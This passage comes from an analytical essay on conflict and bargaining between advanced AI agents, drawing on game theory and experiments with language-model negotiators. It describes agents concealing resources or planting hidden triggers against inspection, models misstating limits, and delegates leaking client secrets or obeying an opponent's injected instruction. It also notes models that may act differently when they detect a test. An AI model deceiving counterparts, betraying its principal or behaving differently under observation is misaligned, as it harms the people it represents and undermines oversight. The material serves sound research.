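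The successor can't easily tell whether it has received everything. Suppose A and B each own half of all resources, and the successor will use 60 percent of what it receives for A's goals and 40 percent for B's. If both hand over everything, A gets 0.6 of the total. If A secretly keeps 0.05, it gets 60 percent of the remaining 0.95 plus the hidden 0.05, or 0.62. B has an even stronger reason to hide resources, because it gets back only 40 percent of whatever it hands over.

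A critic in the same discussion objected that the agents would have to prove that the successor controlled all the relevant resources. The critic added that the simultaneous shutdown would give them an opportunity to cheat. A small hidden reserve might do little harm if the successor controlled everything else and could defend itself, but the reserve would be much more dangerous if a single surprise attack could destroy the successor.

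### Limits that would remain and limits that might not

Some problems would remain however capable the agents became. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no general procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as eventually attacking. (The exceptions are trivial properties that every program has or that none has.)

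Rice's theorem doesn't prevent B from verifying a particular program, and A can choose to write one that is easy to verify. B can encourage this by cooperating only with code it understands. Critch and colleagues point out that some open-source agents can reward others for being legible as well as cooperative, without becoming exploitable.

Proofs may also be too long to find. Take a program that searches all proofs up to some length limit for one showing that it will defect, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So the search fails and the program defects. Any proof that it defects must therefore be longer than the limit, because the search would have found a shorter one.

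Duclaux and colleagues use this argument to show that proving a search will fail may take more work than the search itself. FairBot might therefore defect against a program that cooperates only because one of its own searches fails. Whether this happens in the cases they examined depends on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs.

Sometimes the only way to learn what a program will do is to run it. If A takes a month to make a decision using all its hardware, B may need similar hardware for a month to predict that one decision. Nested simulations can take much longer. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions long run times as a weakness of Oesterheld's approach. In his program, each simulation starts at most one more. If both agents' programs simulated each other twice to get a better estimate, each run would start 1.9 others on average, and the expected number of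 runs would be infinite. An agent could also contain harmful behaviour that no practical inspection would find, such as behaviour triggered only by an input the inspector can't guess.

Other obstacles depend on how and when the agents develop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) warns that if the first agents are large neural networks, their rivals may be unable to prove anything useful about them. Later agents might rebuild themselves in a form that is easier to check. One online commenter expected agents with clearly separated goals to replace the others eventually, because they could merge more easily and benefit from better coordination. But rebuilding takes time, and an agent racing against a rival may not want to delay, especially if the rebuilt version would be less capable.

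### Does greater intelligence favour deception or detection?

In the 2017 discussion, one participant expected a superintelligence to find a way to prove its rationality, and another thought it could fake any such proof. DiGiovanni thought it plausible that AGIs would solve the authentication problem in ways humans can't anticipate, but just as plausible that they would discover new methods of deception.

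One argument in favor of the detector is that an honest agent can help. If A wants B to believe it, A can write simpler code, use hardware B has examined, and accept tests B has designed. B then needs only a test that an honest agent can pass and a deceiver usually can't, rather than a way to see through every possible trick. A forged agent must also fit with everything else B can observe, including its energy use and the history of the machines it runs on.

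A deceiver needs only one weakness in the inspection. It can prepare for years and choose where to hide something, while the inspector has to search everywhere. Planting a secret trigger in a program may take very little computation, even if finding it would take more than anyone has.

Experiments with current AI systems provide a little evidence that disguising code doesn't always hide what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to read 239 short programs and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2 percent of the time when they replaced all the names with meaningless ones. In a separate experiment, agents told to deceive wrote misleading programs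 but didn't substantially outperform their opponents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes further by using language models as approximate interpreters of a rival's code.

But the 239 programs weren't written to fool a reader, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner assumed that the code each agent saw was genuine. Their results suggest that capable readers can see through superficial disguises, but provide little evidence about forged code or about programs as complicated as the agents that read them.

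A gap in ability between the two agents could matter more than how intelligent they both are. A much weaker B can't expect to understand all of A's code, but it may be able to check a proof that A provides, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Duclaux and colleagues relied on this when they used AI systems to write most of their 159,000 lines of formal mathematics. They didn't have to trust those systems, because a separate program checked every theorem. A could likewise give B proofs about a joint successor, if the successor was simple enough for such proofs to exist.

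B cannot use a proof about a program to find out what A has hidden somewhere else. Greater intelligence would give B better sensors for the search, but it might also let A fit a working copy of itself into a much smaller machine.

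## What have experiments with language-model agents found?

Researchers can't observe superintelligences negotiating, but they can have language models bargain with each other and vary what information each one is given and what it can check. In most of these experiments, a buyer and a seller take the place of A and B. Each has a limit, the worst price it would accept, which corresponds to what fighting is worth to A or B. The gap between the two limits is the bargaining range, and its width is the total gain from a deal.

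### Does private information prevent deals?

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and each played 320 trials. In every round, the buyer and the seller sent each other a message and simultaneously named a price. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price. If six rounds passed without a deal, both got nothing. In a quarter of the trials, both agents knew both price limits. In the rest, only the buyer knew both, only the seller knew both, or each knew only its own.

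The agents made a deal in 97.5 to 100 percent of trials, whatever they knew. This is weak evidence against the theory that private information makes bargaining fail, because the design made agreement easy. For rice, the seller's minimum price was always between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum between $2.10 and $3.00, so a price of $2.10 was acceptable to every possible pair. Similarly, a split according to the odds is acceptable to every A and B that are unsure only of each other's costs.

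The bargaining experiment in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) had no such price. It covered ten models: four versions of OpenAI's GPT and two each of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Each agent's limit could be anywhere from 20 to 100. In one condition the agents learned only that some price would benefit them both, which is roughly the position of A and B before a war. With four messages allowed, two copies of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 21 of 30 negotiations in this condition, and in 28 of 30 when they knew both limits exactly. For Grok 4.7, with six messages allowed, the share of negotiations ending in a deal rose from 80 to 100 percent. The samples are small, but the change is in the direction Fearon's theory predicts.

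The deals also became more lopsided. GPT-5.1's agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24 on a scale where 1 is an even split and 0 is a completely one-sided deal. With only two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other can only accept or refuse. A GPT-5.1 seller that knew the buyer's limit took 97.3 percent of the gain when it made the offer and 0.4 percent when the buyer did. This is close to what theory predicts for an ultimatum between agents that know each other's limits.

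Information given to one side generally helped only if that side could use it. Knowing the buyer's limit raised the seller's average gain in all ten models when the seller made the single offer, but in only one of the ten when the buyer made it.

### Do the lies pay?

If one side knows both sides' limits and the other knows only its own, the informed side should do better. It can hold out for a price close to the other side's limit, and it can make claims about its own limit that the other side can't contradict.

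Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the opposite in all five models. An uninformed buyer got between 58 and 70 percent of the total gain, depending on the model, and an uninformed seller got between 62 and 68 percent. Suppose a rice seller's limit is 1.50 dollars and the buyer's is 2.80. An even split would give a price of 2.15, but a buyer that gets 70 percent of the gain pays 1.89, even though the seller knows the buyer would pay up to 2.80. The researchers attribute this to the opening offers. The uninformed agent started from an extreme price, and the informed one moved towards it.

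The informed agents weren't honest either. GPT-5.2, which could see both sides' limits, scored them from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the rival even to their own disadvantage. They averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 meant misleading claims that were technically true. Outright lies about a limit were rare. The averages don't show what share of the agents misstated their limits, and GPT-5.2 was grading some of its own negotiations.

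The uninformed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.7 on a similar scale for credulity, where 2 meant weighing the other side's claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. The averages were lower, between 1.4 and 2.1, when neither side knew the other's limit. The agents with more information misled their rivals and met only mild suspicion, but they got the smaller share.

Individual lies sometimes accompanied good deals for the liar. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller whose minimum price for a loaf of bread was $1.32 claimed it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold the loaf for that price. It got about three quarters of the two sides' combined gain.

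Erdogan and colleagues describe a conversation in which false claims helped to ruin a deal. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a minimum price of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, had a maximum of 26.6. The buyer offered 25. The seller calculated in its private notes that this would give it a profit of 2.6, then told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer reasoned that the seller's cost was probably above 25, raised its offer to 26 and said that it could go no higher. The seller repeated that the price was below its cost and refused, so both got nothing. We can't tell from one conversation how often this happens, but both agents misstated their limits in the hope of a better price, as Fearon would expect.

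Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for the share of the gain it won, never for deception. When they trained only the seller, against a buyer that didn't know the seller's limit, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.44 under one training method and 0.72 under another. Its prices rose by 35 and 47 percent of the total gain, respectively, and its agreement rate fell by 13 and 28 percentage points.

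Under the second method, the average price was above the buyer's limit. A rational buyer would have refused to pay that much, so part of the seller's success came from mistakes that a superintelligent buyer wouldn't make. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals. In one condition, the combined gain fell from 90 to 83 percent of the maximum.

### Does knowing more about a rival create gains or only move them?

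Erdogan and colleagues also had the ten models trade goods at three levels of information, with 90 markets at each level. The agents always knew what each of them owned. At one level they learned nothing about the other's values, at another they learned which good it preferred, and at the third they learned exactly how much it valued each good.

In one of these markets, A has two units of X and one of Y, and B has one of X and two of Y. A values X at 45 and Y at 55, while B values X at 95 and Y at 5. Three trades illustrate the possibilities:

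| Trade | A gains | B gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One X for one Y | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Two X for two Y | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| One X for two Y | 65 | 85 | 150 |

Both agents prefer the second trade to the first, so if they settle for the first, both end up worse off than they could have been. They can find the second trade if each knows which good the other prefers. But if A also knows how badly B wants X, A may hold out for the third.

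Copies of GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7 percent of the maximum total when they knew only each other's preferred good, and 90.8 percent when they knew the exact values. In markets where B had more room to demand terms like those in the third trade, B's gain rose by 11.1 percent of the maximum total and A's fell by 22.5 percent. Other models did better with the exact values. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.1 to 85.6 percent, and GPT-6 Luna from 68.9 to 79.0 percent.

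A lower total in this experiment isn't always a bargaining failure in Clifton's sense. In the example, no trade gives both agents more than the third does. A payment from B to A could make both prefer the second trade to the third, but these agents had no money.

The waste was clearer in an auction. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final, sealed price. A computer matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and a matched pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. When the agents knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, two copies of the same model usually named compatible prices. When they knew every value and cost exactly, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less. The share of possible gains achieved fell for nine of the ten models, including from 94.6 to 64.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97.4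 to 62.1 percent for Grok 4.7.

A buyer and a seller who fail to trade in this way would both have preferred almost any price between their limits. The failure looks like miscoordination, Clifton's third cause of conflict. Private information can't be the cause, since they had none. An agent has some reason to make modest demands when it doesn't know its rival's limit, and it loses that reason when it knows the limit exactly.

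In a smaller version with four models, giving exact values only to the buyers or only to the sellers mainly shifted the gains towards the side that had them.

More information helped when good trades were hard to find. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, knowing exact values raised the total for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1's total rose from 63.8 to 80.4 percent of the maximum.

A mediator also used exact values well. In one variation, a third copy of the model proposed a trade to maximise the total, and both agents had to accept it privately. With full information, the mediator came close to the maximum, whereas direct talks in the same markets went better when the agents knew only each other's preferred good. But the experimenters gave this mediator the true values, whereas the mediator that Hörner and colleagues studied has to give the agents a reason to report truthfully.

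### Claims that the listener can check

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) gave a sender private facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. The sender could make claims about as many of the facts as it liked, but each claim slightly lowered its score. The receiver could check a few of the facts, which lowered its own score, and then had to estimate all of them. Half of the facts couldn't be checked. The sender scored higher if the receiver's estimates were high for some facts and accurate for others. If a conclusive check contradicted any of the sender's claims, the sender lost its whole reward for persuading the receiver.

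Five models played both sender and receiver: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash. Each sender met each receiver in 90 episodes with 12 facts and another 90 with 24 facts.

Some senders lied less about facts the receiver could check. Each sender's misstatement score reflects how far its claims were from the truth and how much each fact mattered. In the smaller version, GPT-5-mini scored 0.21 for uncheckable facts and 0.04 for checkable ones, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.38 and 0.20. Gemini 3 Flash didn't follow this pattern, and GPT-4.1-mini hardly misstated anything.

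Mahmud and colleagues reran one pairing, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver, to test whether checking claims changes the kind of deception. When claims cost nothing and the receiver could check none of them, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about anything the sender mentioned, fabrication nearly disappeared, and the sender left out unfavourable facts instead. False claims could no longer fool the receiver, so the sender had little alternative to omission. Other models might respond differently.

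In the larger version, senders left out half or more of the information, weighted by importance, yet three of the five receivers estimated the missing facts at almost exactly their average values. If unraveling had worked, the receivers would have treated silence as bad news, and omission wouldn't have helped the senders. The receivers' estimates were partly reasonable, because every claim cost money and a sender might have stayed silent to save it. Theory doesn't predict full disclosure under those conditions. But the senders were also choosing which facts to leave out, and these three receivers barely allowed for that.

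Receivers also made the opposite mistake of rejecting true claims. GPT-5-mini did this more often than any other model, and Bayesian listeners do it too when lies are frequent. In the smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini estimated the facts almost as well as the best receiver but spent so much on checks that its average payoff was −0.20, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5-mini.

Mahmud and colleagues then told Grok 4.1 Fast how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim. In the larger version, the model's checking costs fell by almost 19 percent and its payoff rose by 6.5 percent. However, they reused the senders' old messages, so the experiment did not test whether senders would lie more once they expected fewer checks, which would determine whether the savings lasted in an inspection game.

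None of these receivers could examine the sender itself. The models that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested could read a rival's program, but only in games where the code was guaranteed to be genuine.

### Deals that fail the agent's own side

An agreement is worth less to B if the program that negotiated it didn't represent A properly. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 models with publicly available weights as negotiators for a person with a refund to claim, a bill to dispute or something to sell. Each model faced 1,435 scenarios against a scripted opponent.

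The models reached 13,755 agreements, and in 48 percent of them the model had accepted terms below its client's limit, acted without a required approval or revealed something confidential. The rate ranged from 18 percent for the most reliable model to 96 percent for the least reliable. Models that closed more deals generally served their clients better, but a completed deal was poor evidence that the model had done what its client wanted.

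Models revealed a client's limit in 2 to 80 percent of scenarios, depending on the model, and most revealed it more often than they broke it. Liu could measure the resulting loss because the scripted opponent, once told the limit, offered exactly that limit and refused to move. A simple rule-based negotiator got 70 percent of the available gain, but got nothing when Liu added one sentence that revealed the limit. The scripted opponent is a better model of a ruthless superintelligence than the informed agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, which conceded even though they knew their rivals' limits.

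When an opponent's message contained a hidden instruction, such as a demand for the client's passport number disguised as a compliance check, the models also obeyed it in 5 to 57 percent of cases. Liu tested loyalty to a client, not honesty towards a rival, but the two are connected because if A bargains through a smaller program that B can manipulate, A may refuse to honour the agreement.

### How far do the results carry?

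The agents played the roles they were given, and sometimes the role included deception. Mahmud and colleagues told their senders to choose which values to claim so as to maximise their own payoff, so some of the fabrication came from following instructions. The instructions in *Used Car Salesbots?* didn't ask for lies, so the sellers' misleading behaviour is better evidence of what models do by default.

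The stakes were also tiny, and usually imaginary. An agent that failed to make a deal got nothing, whereas A and B would lose part of what they have. The software carried out every agreement, so no agent could break a promise later or use the talks to prepare an attack. Agents did trade real goods in a trial Anthropic ran in December 2025. Erdogan and colleagues report that Claude agents bargained on behalf of about seventy people and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. According to Liu, Anthropic found that the quality of the model affected prices and that users didn't notice. If that holds more widely, the weaker side in a negotiation may not know that it is getting a worse deal.

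In most of the experiments with two models, each bargained against a copy of itself. Copies may share habits, such as favouring even splits, that unrelated models would not. Erdogan and colleagues therefore also paired four models from different companies with one another. In auctions, all six pairings again did worse with exact information, by 5 to 15 percentage points. But these models may have learned from much of the same text, and they have far more in common than two agents built by different civilisations would.

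The models are also far from the ideal reasoners that the theory assumes. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price in 13 of 180 negotiations where it didn't know its rival's limit, and in 11 of those it recommended refusing in its own written explanation. Greater ability might remove such blunders without making agents better at coordinating. Claude Opus 5.5 is the more capable of the two Claude models, yet its result in the auction fell by 30 points when it had exact information, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell by less than two. All the models ran with low reasoning effort and might have done better with more time to think.

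A model may also realise that it is in an experiment. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5 percent of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. However, Opus 4.6 mentioned tests unprompted less often than Opus 4.5 did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no mention of a test in at least 93.9 percent of answers from six other models but, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If models bargain more honestly when they suspect a test, simulated markets will make them look more trustworthy than they are.

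## Would cooperation follow if intentions could be verified?

Suppose A and B had solved the problems of forged code and staged behaviour, so that each could see exactly what the other wants and currently plans to do. A would no longer misjudge what B would accept, which removes one cause of war. But plans can change, and an agent that understands its rival perfectly may still have a good reason to attack.

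### A rival that is growing stronger

In Fearon's model of preventive war, two sides, A and B, have no private information, and their motives never change. They dispute a resource that yields 1 in every round, and they discount each later round by δ. In each round A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole resource from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first round, then rises to p₂ and stays there.

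Suppose p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.8, δ is 0.9, and war costs each side 1. The resource is then worth 10 in total. If B attacks at once, B expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 and A expects 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. Both would do better with a deal that gave B 65 percent of the resource in every round, which would be worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A.

But from the second round on, fighting is worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to B. A can then demand 90 percent in every round, and B will do no better by fighting. To compensate B in advance, A can give it at most everything the resource yields in the first round, which is worth 1. The later rounds add 0.9 × 1, so peace is worth at most 1.9 to B. Fighting in the first round is worth 6, so B attacks.

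In general, B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

Here the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01. (The formula assumes that A can't take everything in later rounds. If war costs B 2 or more, A can, and B then attacks unless war would cost it at least 6.)

Reading A's mind doesn't help B. Even if A sincerely intends to leave B its 65 percent, B can see A's goals and work out what A will do once it is stronger. Fearon emphasises that a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, so B need not fear an attack from A to have a reason to fight.

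Fearon illustrates this with Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have gained by promising not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. He doesn't think fear of Russia's growth caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. The fear probably made them more willing to risk war.

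A slower rise gives A time to compensate B. With the same numbers, the inequality implies that A's chance of winning can safely rise only from 0.3 to about 0.34 in one round. If the rise to 0.8 takes at least eight rounds, A can prevent a war by giving B nearly everything the resource yields during that time. A superintelligent agent wouldn't have this option if it improved its weapons much faster than it could hand anything over.

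A could also give up its new strength. If its chance of winning stayed at 0.3, A could demand 40 percent in every round, which is worth 4 in total, compared with 2 from a war. Fearon notes that European states sometimes did something similar when they let rivals make compensating gains. But if A's advantage is a weapon design, A could promise to delete it and secretly keep a copy.

Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. War followed, though both sides clearly wanted to avoid it. Fearon adds that this problem arises only if even the smallest possible concession sharply changes the odds of winning a war. Two agents that can divide territory very finely might therefore avoid this problem.

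These models may predict too many wars. According to *Peaceful Uncertainty*, they ignore that states are unsure of the balance of power and keep revising their estimates of it. A sudden advantage is less dangerous in a model that includes this uncertainty, and the study reports supporting evidence from data on power shifts and wars. Perfect knowledge of a rival's strength might therefore remove something that helps keep the peace.

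### Arming in secret

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in arms. If a rival can see a state's decision to arm, the rival's threat to attack first deters the state and peace holds. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only once it is too late to prevent. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

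Suppose A and B have agreed on 65 percent for B. A has a 0.3 chance of winning a war, but it can raise that to 0.8 in the second round by spending 1 on secret weapons. If B could see the weapons being built, it would attack immediately, and A would get 2 from the war minus the 1 it spent on weapons, for a total of 1. A would rather keep the agreement, which is worth 3.5 to it.

If B can't see A arming and doesn't attack, arming is worth 0.35 + 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.45 to A and leaves B with 1.55. Both agents must therefore randomize in equilibrium. A arms about 10 percent of the time and B attacks about 80 percent of the time, so about nine in ten attacks hit an A that has kept its promise not to arm.

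Reading A's intentions on the day it signs the agreement wouldn't prevent this, because A could decide to arm the next day. B would need to keep reading A's intentions, or keep watching every place where A could build weapons. Even then, B could deter only the growth that A chooses. If A gets stronger just by learning more about physics, there may be no decision for B to deter.

### Two honest demands for 60 percent

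Two agents can also end up in conflict when neither is growing or has lied. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a disputed resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

In the 100-dollar dispute, where fighting is worth 30 dollars to each side, if only one agent binds itself to demand 60 dollars, the other accepts 40 rather than fight. If neither binds itself, they split the money evenly, and if both do, they fight. In one equilibrium, each agent binds itself half the time, so they fight one time in four and average 45 dollars each. Each knows everything about the other's strength, costs and goals, but not whether the other is binding itself at that moment.

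An agent could promise to withdraw its demand if the other agent turned out to have made an incompatible one. But DiGiovanni explains that a rival that knew about the promise could safely demand more, so each agent may prefer a demand that it can't withdraw.

### Commitment races

An agent gains by committing first because a rival that learns about the commitment does best to give in. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could push agents to commit as early as possible, where "early" means before they have learned much about each other or thought carefully about what to demand. An agent that studies its rival first may discover a commitment it has to yield to, so it has a reason to commit before looking.

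In his example, two AGIs each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

Suppose war would leave both A and B with nothing, A's gain is proportional to its share of the resource, and B's gain is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives A 66.7 percent, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8 percent. If, only to protect themselves from exploitation, A has committed to fight for 66.7 percent and B has committed to fight any demand above 61.8 percent, they will go to war over less than 5 percent of the resource.

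Kokotajlo argues that even superintelligent agents may make the commitment before they are wise enough to foresee this, since waiting to become wiser means letting others go first. He isn't certain that the problem is serious. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that an agent could avoid simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster.

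One reader of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* expected smart agents to solve the problem with a policy that makes unfair demands unprofitable without destroying everything. For instance, B could accept a demand for $60 65% of the time and otherwise fight. A would then expect $49.50 from the demand, slightly less than from an even split. The reply was that A might have committed to the demand earlier, when it expected B to follow some other policy. They would then still fight 35% of the time.

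### When better observation makes things worse

Greater transparency can make dangerous commitments rarer or more common. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a country under close watch would have trouble building a doomsday device in secret. But transparency can also encourage commitments, since a driver in the game of Chicken has little reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it. Clifton leaves open which effect is stronger.

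Suppose only A can bind itself to demand 60 of the 100 dollars. B insists on half unless it learns about A's commitment in time, which happens with probability v. A expects

60v + 30(1 − v)

dollars from binding itself, and 50 from an even split, so it binds itself only if v is above two thirds. If v is 0.5, A leaves the commitment alone and there is no fight. If better sensors raise v to 0.8, A makes the commitment and they fight one time in five. Perfect sensors would prevent the fight, but B would get only 40 dollars.

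Threats work in a similar way. Suppose A can demand 0.2 from B and threaten damage that would lower B's payoff by 0.3 and its own by 0.05. If A can't bind itself, B ignores the threat, because A would only lose by carrying it out. If A can prove that it has bound itself, most agents in B's position will give in, but one in ten has already bound itself never to do so, and A can't tell which. A gains an average of 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.175 by threatening, so it makes the threat every time and carries it out one time in ten. This damage wouldn't have happened if A had been unable to prove its commitment.

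If A could also verify which agents would refuse, it would not threaten them, and the others would want to bind themselves to refuse too. But A might then commit to its threats before checking. Human law limits this kind of commitment. As Clifton notes, people can sign enforceable contracts, which have made a great deal of trade possible, but they typically can't have the law jail them for failing to carry out a threat. Two superintelligences would have no such law unless they made one.

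### Safe Pareto improvements

Conditional commitments could prevent some of these failures. A could bind itself to leave B 65 percent in every round if B binds itself not to attack. Both would do better than in a preventive war. But the commitment would have to restrain a future A that might be far more capable than the A that made it.

Agents that can't agree on a fair division might still agree to make disagreement less destructive. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that all of them do at least as well as they would have otherwise, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a "surrogate goal" in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto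 improvements*.

In the threat example, B could build a successor that minds a certain worthless statue being built slightly more than it minds losing 0.3. If A loses only 0.01 by building the statue, A will threaten to build it instead of threatening real damage. B's successor gives in as often as B would have. When it refuses, one time in ten, A builds the statue and B loses nothing it originally cared about.

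For this to work, A must be convinced that B's successor really minds the statue. The successor must also be no more stubborn than B would have been with real damage at stake, or A will refuse to switch threats. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

Another version keeps the agents' demands the same but replaces the war that follows when those demands collide. The agents might honour the result of a simulated war. They could also fall back on an outcome that gives each agent only what it would have got by giving in. In the 100-dollar dispute, that is 40 dollars each instead of 30. If each agent still binds itself half the time, each agent's average payoff rises from 45 dollars to 47.50.

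But the fallback makes it safer to demand 60. A collision is now no worse for an agent than giving in, so each does at least as well by binding itself to that demand every time. If both do, they get 40 dollars each, less than they averaged when a collision meant war. An agent should accept the fallback only if it can confirm that the fallback hasn't led its rival to demand more.

This requires B to know not only A's present intentions but also what A *would* have demanded if B had refused to take part. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose to participate. Their results assume that the agents commit independently of each other and can verify such counterfactual behaviour precisely. The agents must also not expect rivals who opt out to bargain harder against those who take part. Agents could still disagree about which safe improvement to adopt,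 but the 2024 results avoid this problem by letting each agent offer a set of acceptable ones.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default but thinks they could accidentally lose the option. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed all the humans, the AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal.

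### Promises that others can check afterwards

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for safe improvements that don't require anyone to inspect a rival's reasoning. Players promise to act in certain ways, and others can see afterwards whether they did.

In their main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by an announcement or by sending its navy. If both expect to win by sending the navy, no single settlement will satisfy both. They agree instead to write "announce" or "navy" on slips of paper, turn them over together, and carry out a plan that they have fixed in advance for each combination. The payoffs are:

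| Choices | Original dispute | With the slips of paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

Every payoff v in the original dispute becomes 0.6v + 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for the last case, but their formula gives −4, which the countries can reach with an even lottery between a naval war and two announcements.) The other improvements come mostly from a lottery for the whole seaway, which is worth 8 to the country that wins it and −1 to the other. When only one country has written "navy", it wins two times out of three, so it averages 5 and the other averages 2.

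Because the new game has the same structure as the old one, a country that would have sent its navy should write "navy". Neither country then does worse than it would have in the old game, whatever the outcome there, and at least one does better. This assumes that players treat games with the same structure alike, and that options that are always worse than some alternative don't affect how they play. An agent that saw the slips of paper as a harmless formality might write "navy" more often, and the guarantee would fail.

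The countries must also keep their promises. The loser of the lottery is supposed to accept −1, but it could get 10 by claiming only the disputed part while its rival claims everything. Any punishment for breaking the promise must therefore lower its payoff by more than 11. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that courts or loss of reputation could provide this punishment. Two superintelligences have no court, and reputation matters little to an agent that can eliminate everyone who knows it broke a promise.

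For the same reason, none of these schemes stops the preventive war between a declining B and a rising A. A simulated war in the first round would give B a 70 percent chance of winning the whole resource, with no damage to either side. But if B won, A would still exist, and in the next round it would be strong enough to take 90 percent back. A real war would do B more harm, but if B won it, A couldn't demand a different result later.

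## What agreements can hold without full verification?

Even when neither side is gaining on the other, B can rarely be certain that A will keep an agreement. B only needs enough confidence in A to make the risk worth taking. The confidence required depends on what B would gain if A is honest and lose if A is not.

### The trust threshold

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) models this decision for states that can't tell whether a rival is trustworthy. A trustworthy agent prefers to return cooperation, while an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit it and so always cheats in a single meeting.

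Suppose a trustworthy B gets 10 if both agents cooperate, 5 if it exploits an A that cooperates, and 0 if neither cooperates. If B cooperates and A cheats, B loses 30. Let t be the probability, in B's estimate, that A is trustworthy and will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 10t − 30(1 − t) to B and cheating is worth 5t, so B should cooperate only if

40t − 30 ≥ 5t,

which means that t must be at least 6/7, or about 86 percent. If both agents are trustworthy but each is only 80 percent sure of the other, neither cooperates, and each misses a gain of 10. Political scientists call this kind of failure a security dilemma.

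If B would lose L instead of 30 from a betrayal, the threshold becomes L/(L + 5). B needs to be only 50 percent sure of A when L is 5, but 99.8 percent sure when L is 3,000, perhaps because A could destroy nearly everything B has.

### Starting small

B could first try a deal at one tenth of the stakes, where the payoffs are 1, 0.5, 0 and −3. Suppose an untrustworthy A cheats at the first opportunity. B then loses 3, learns what A is like and refuses the full deal. If A is trustworthy, B gets 1 from the small deal and 10 from the full one. If B cheated in the small deal it would get 0.5 from a trustworthy A, but A would refuse to go further. B should therefore take the first step if

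11t − 3(1 − t) ≥ 0.5t,

or when t is at least 2/9. The required trust has fallen from 86 percent to about 22 percent.

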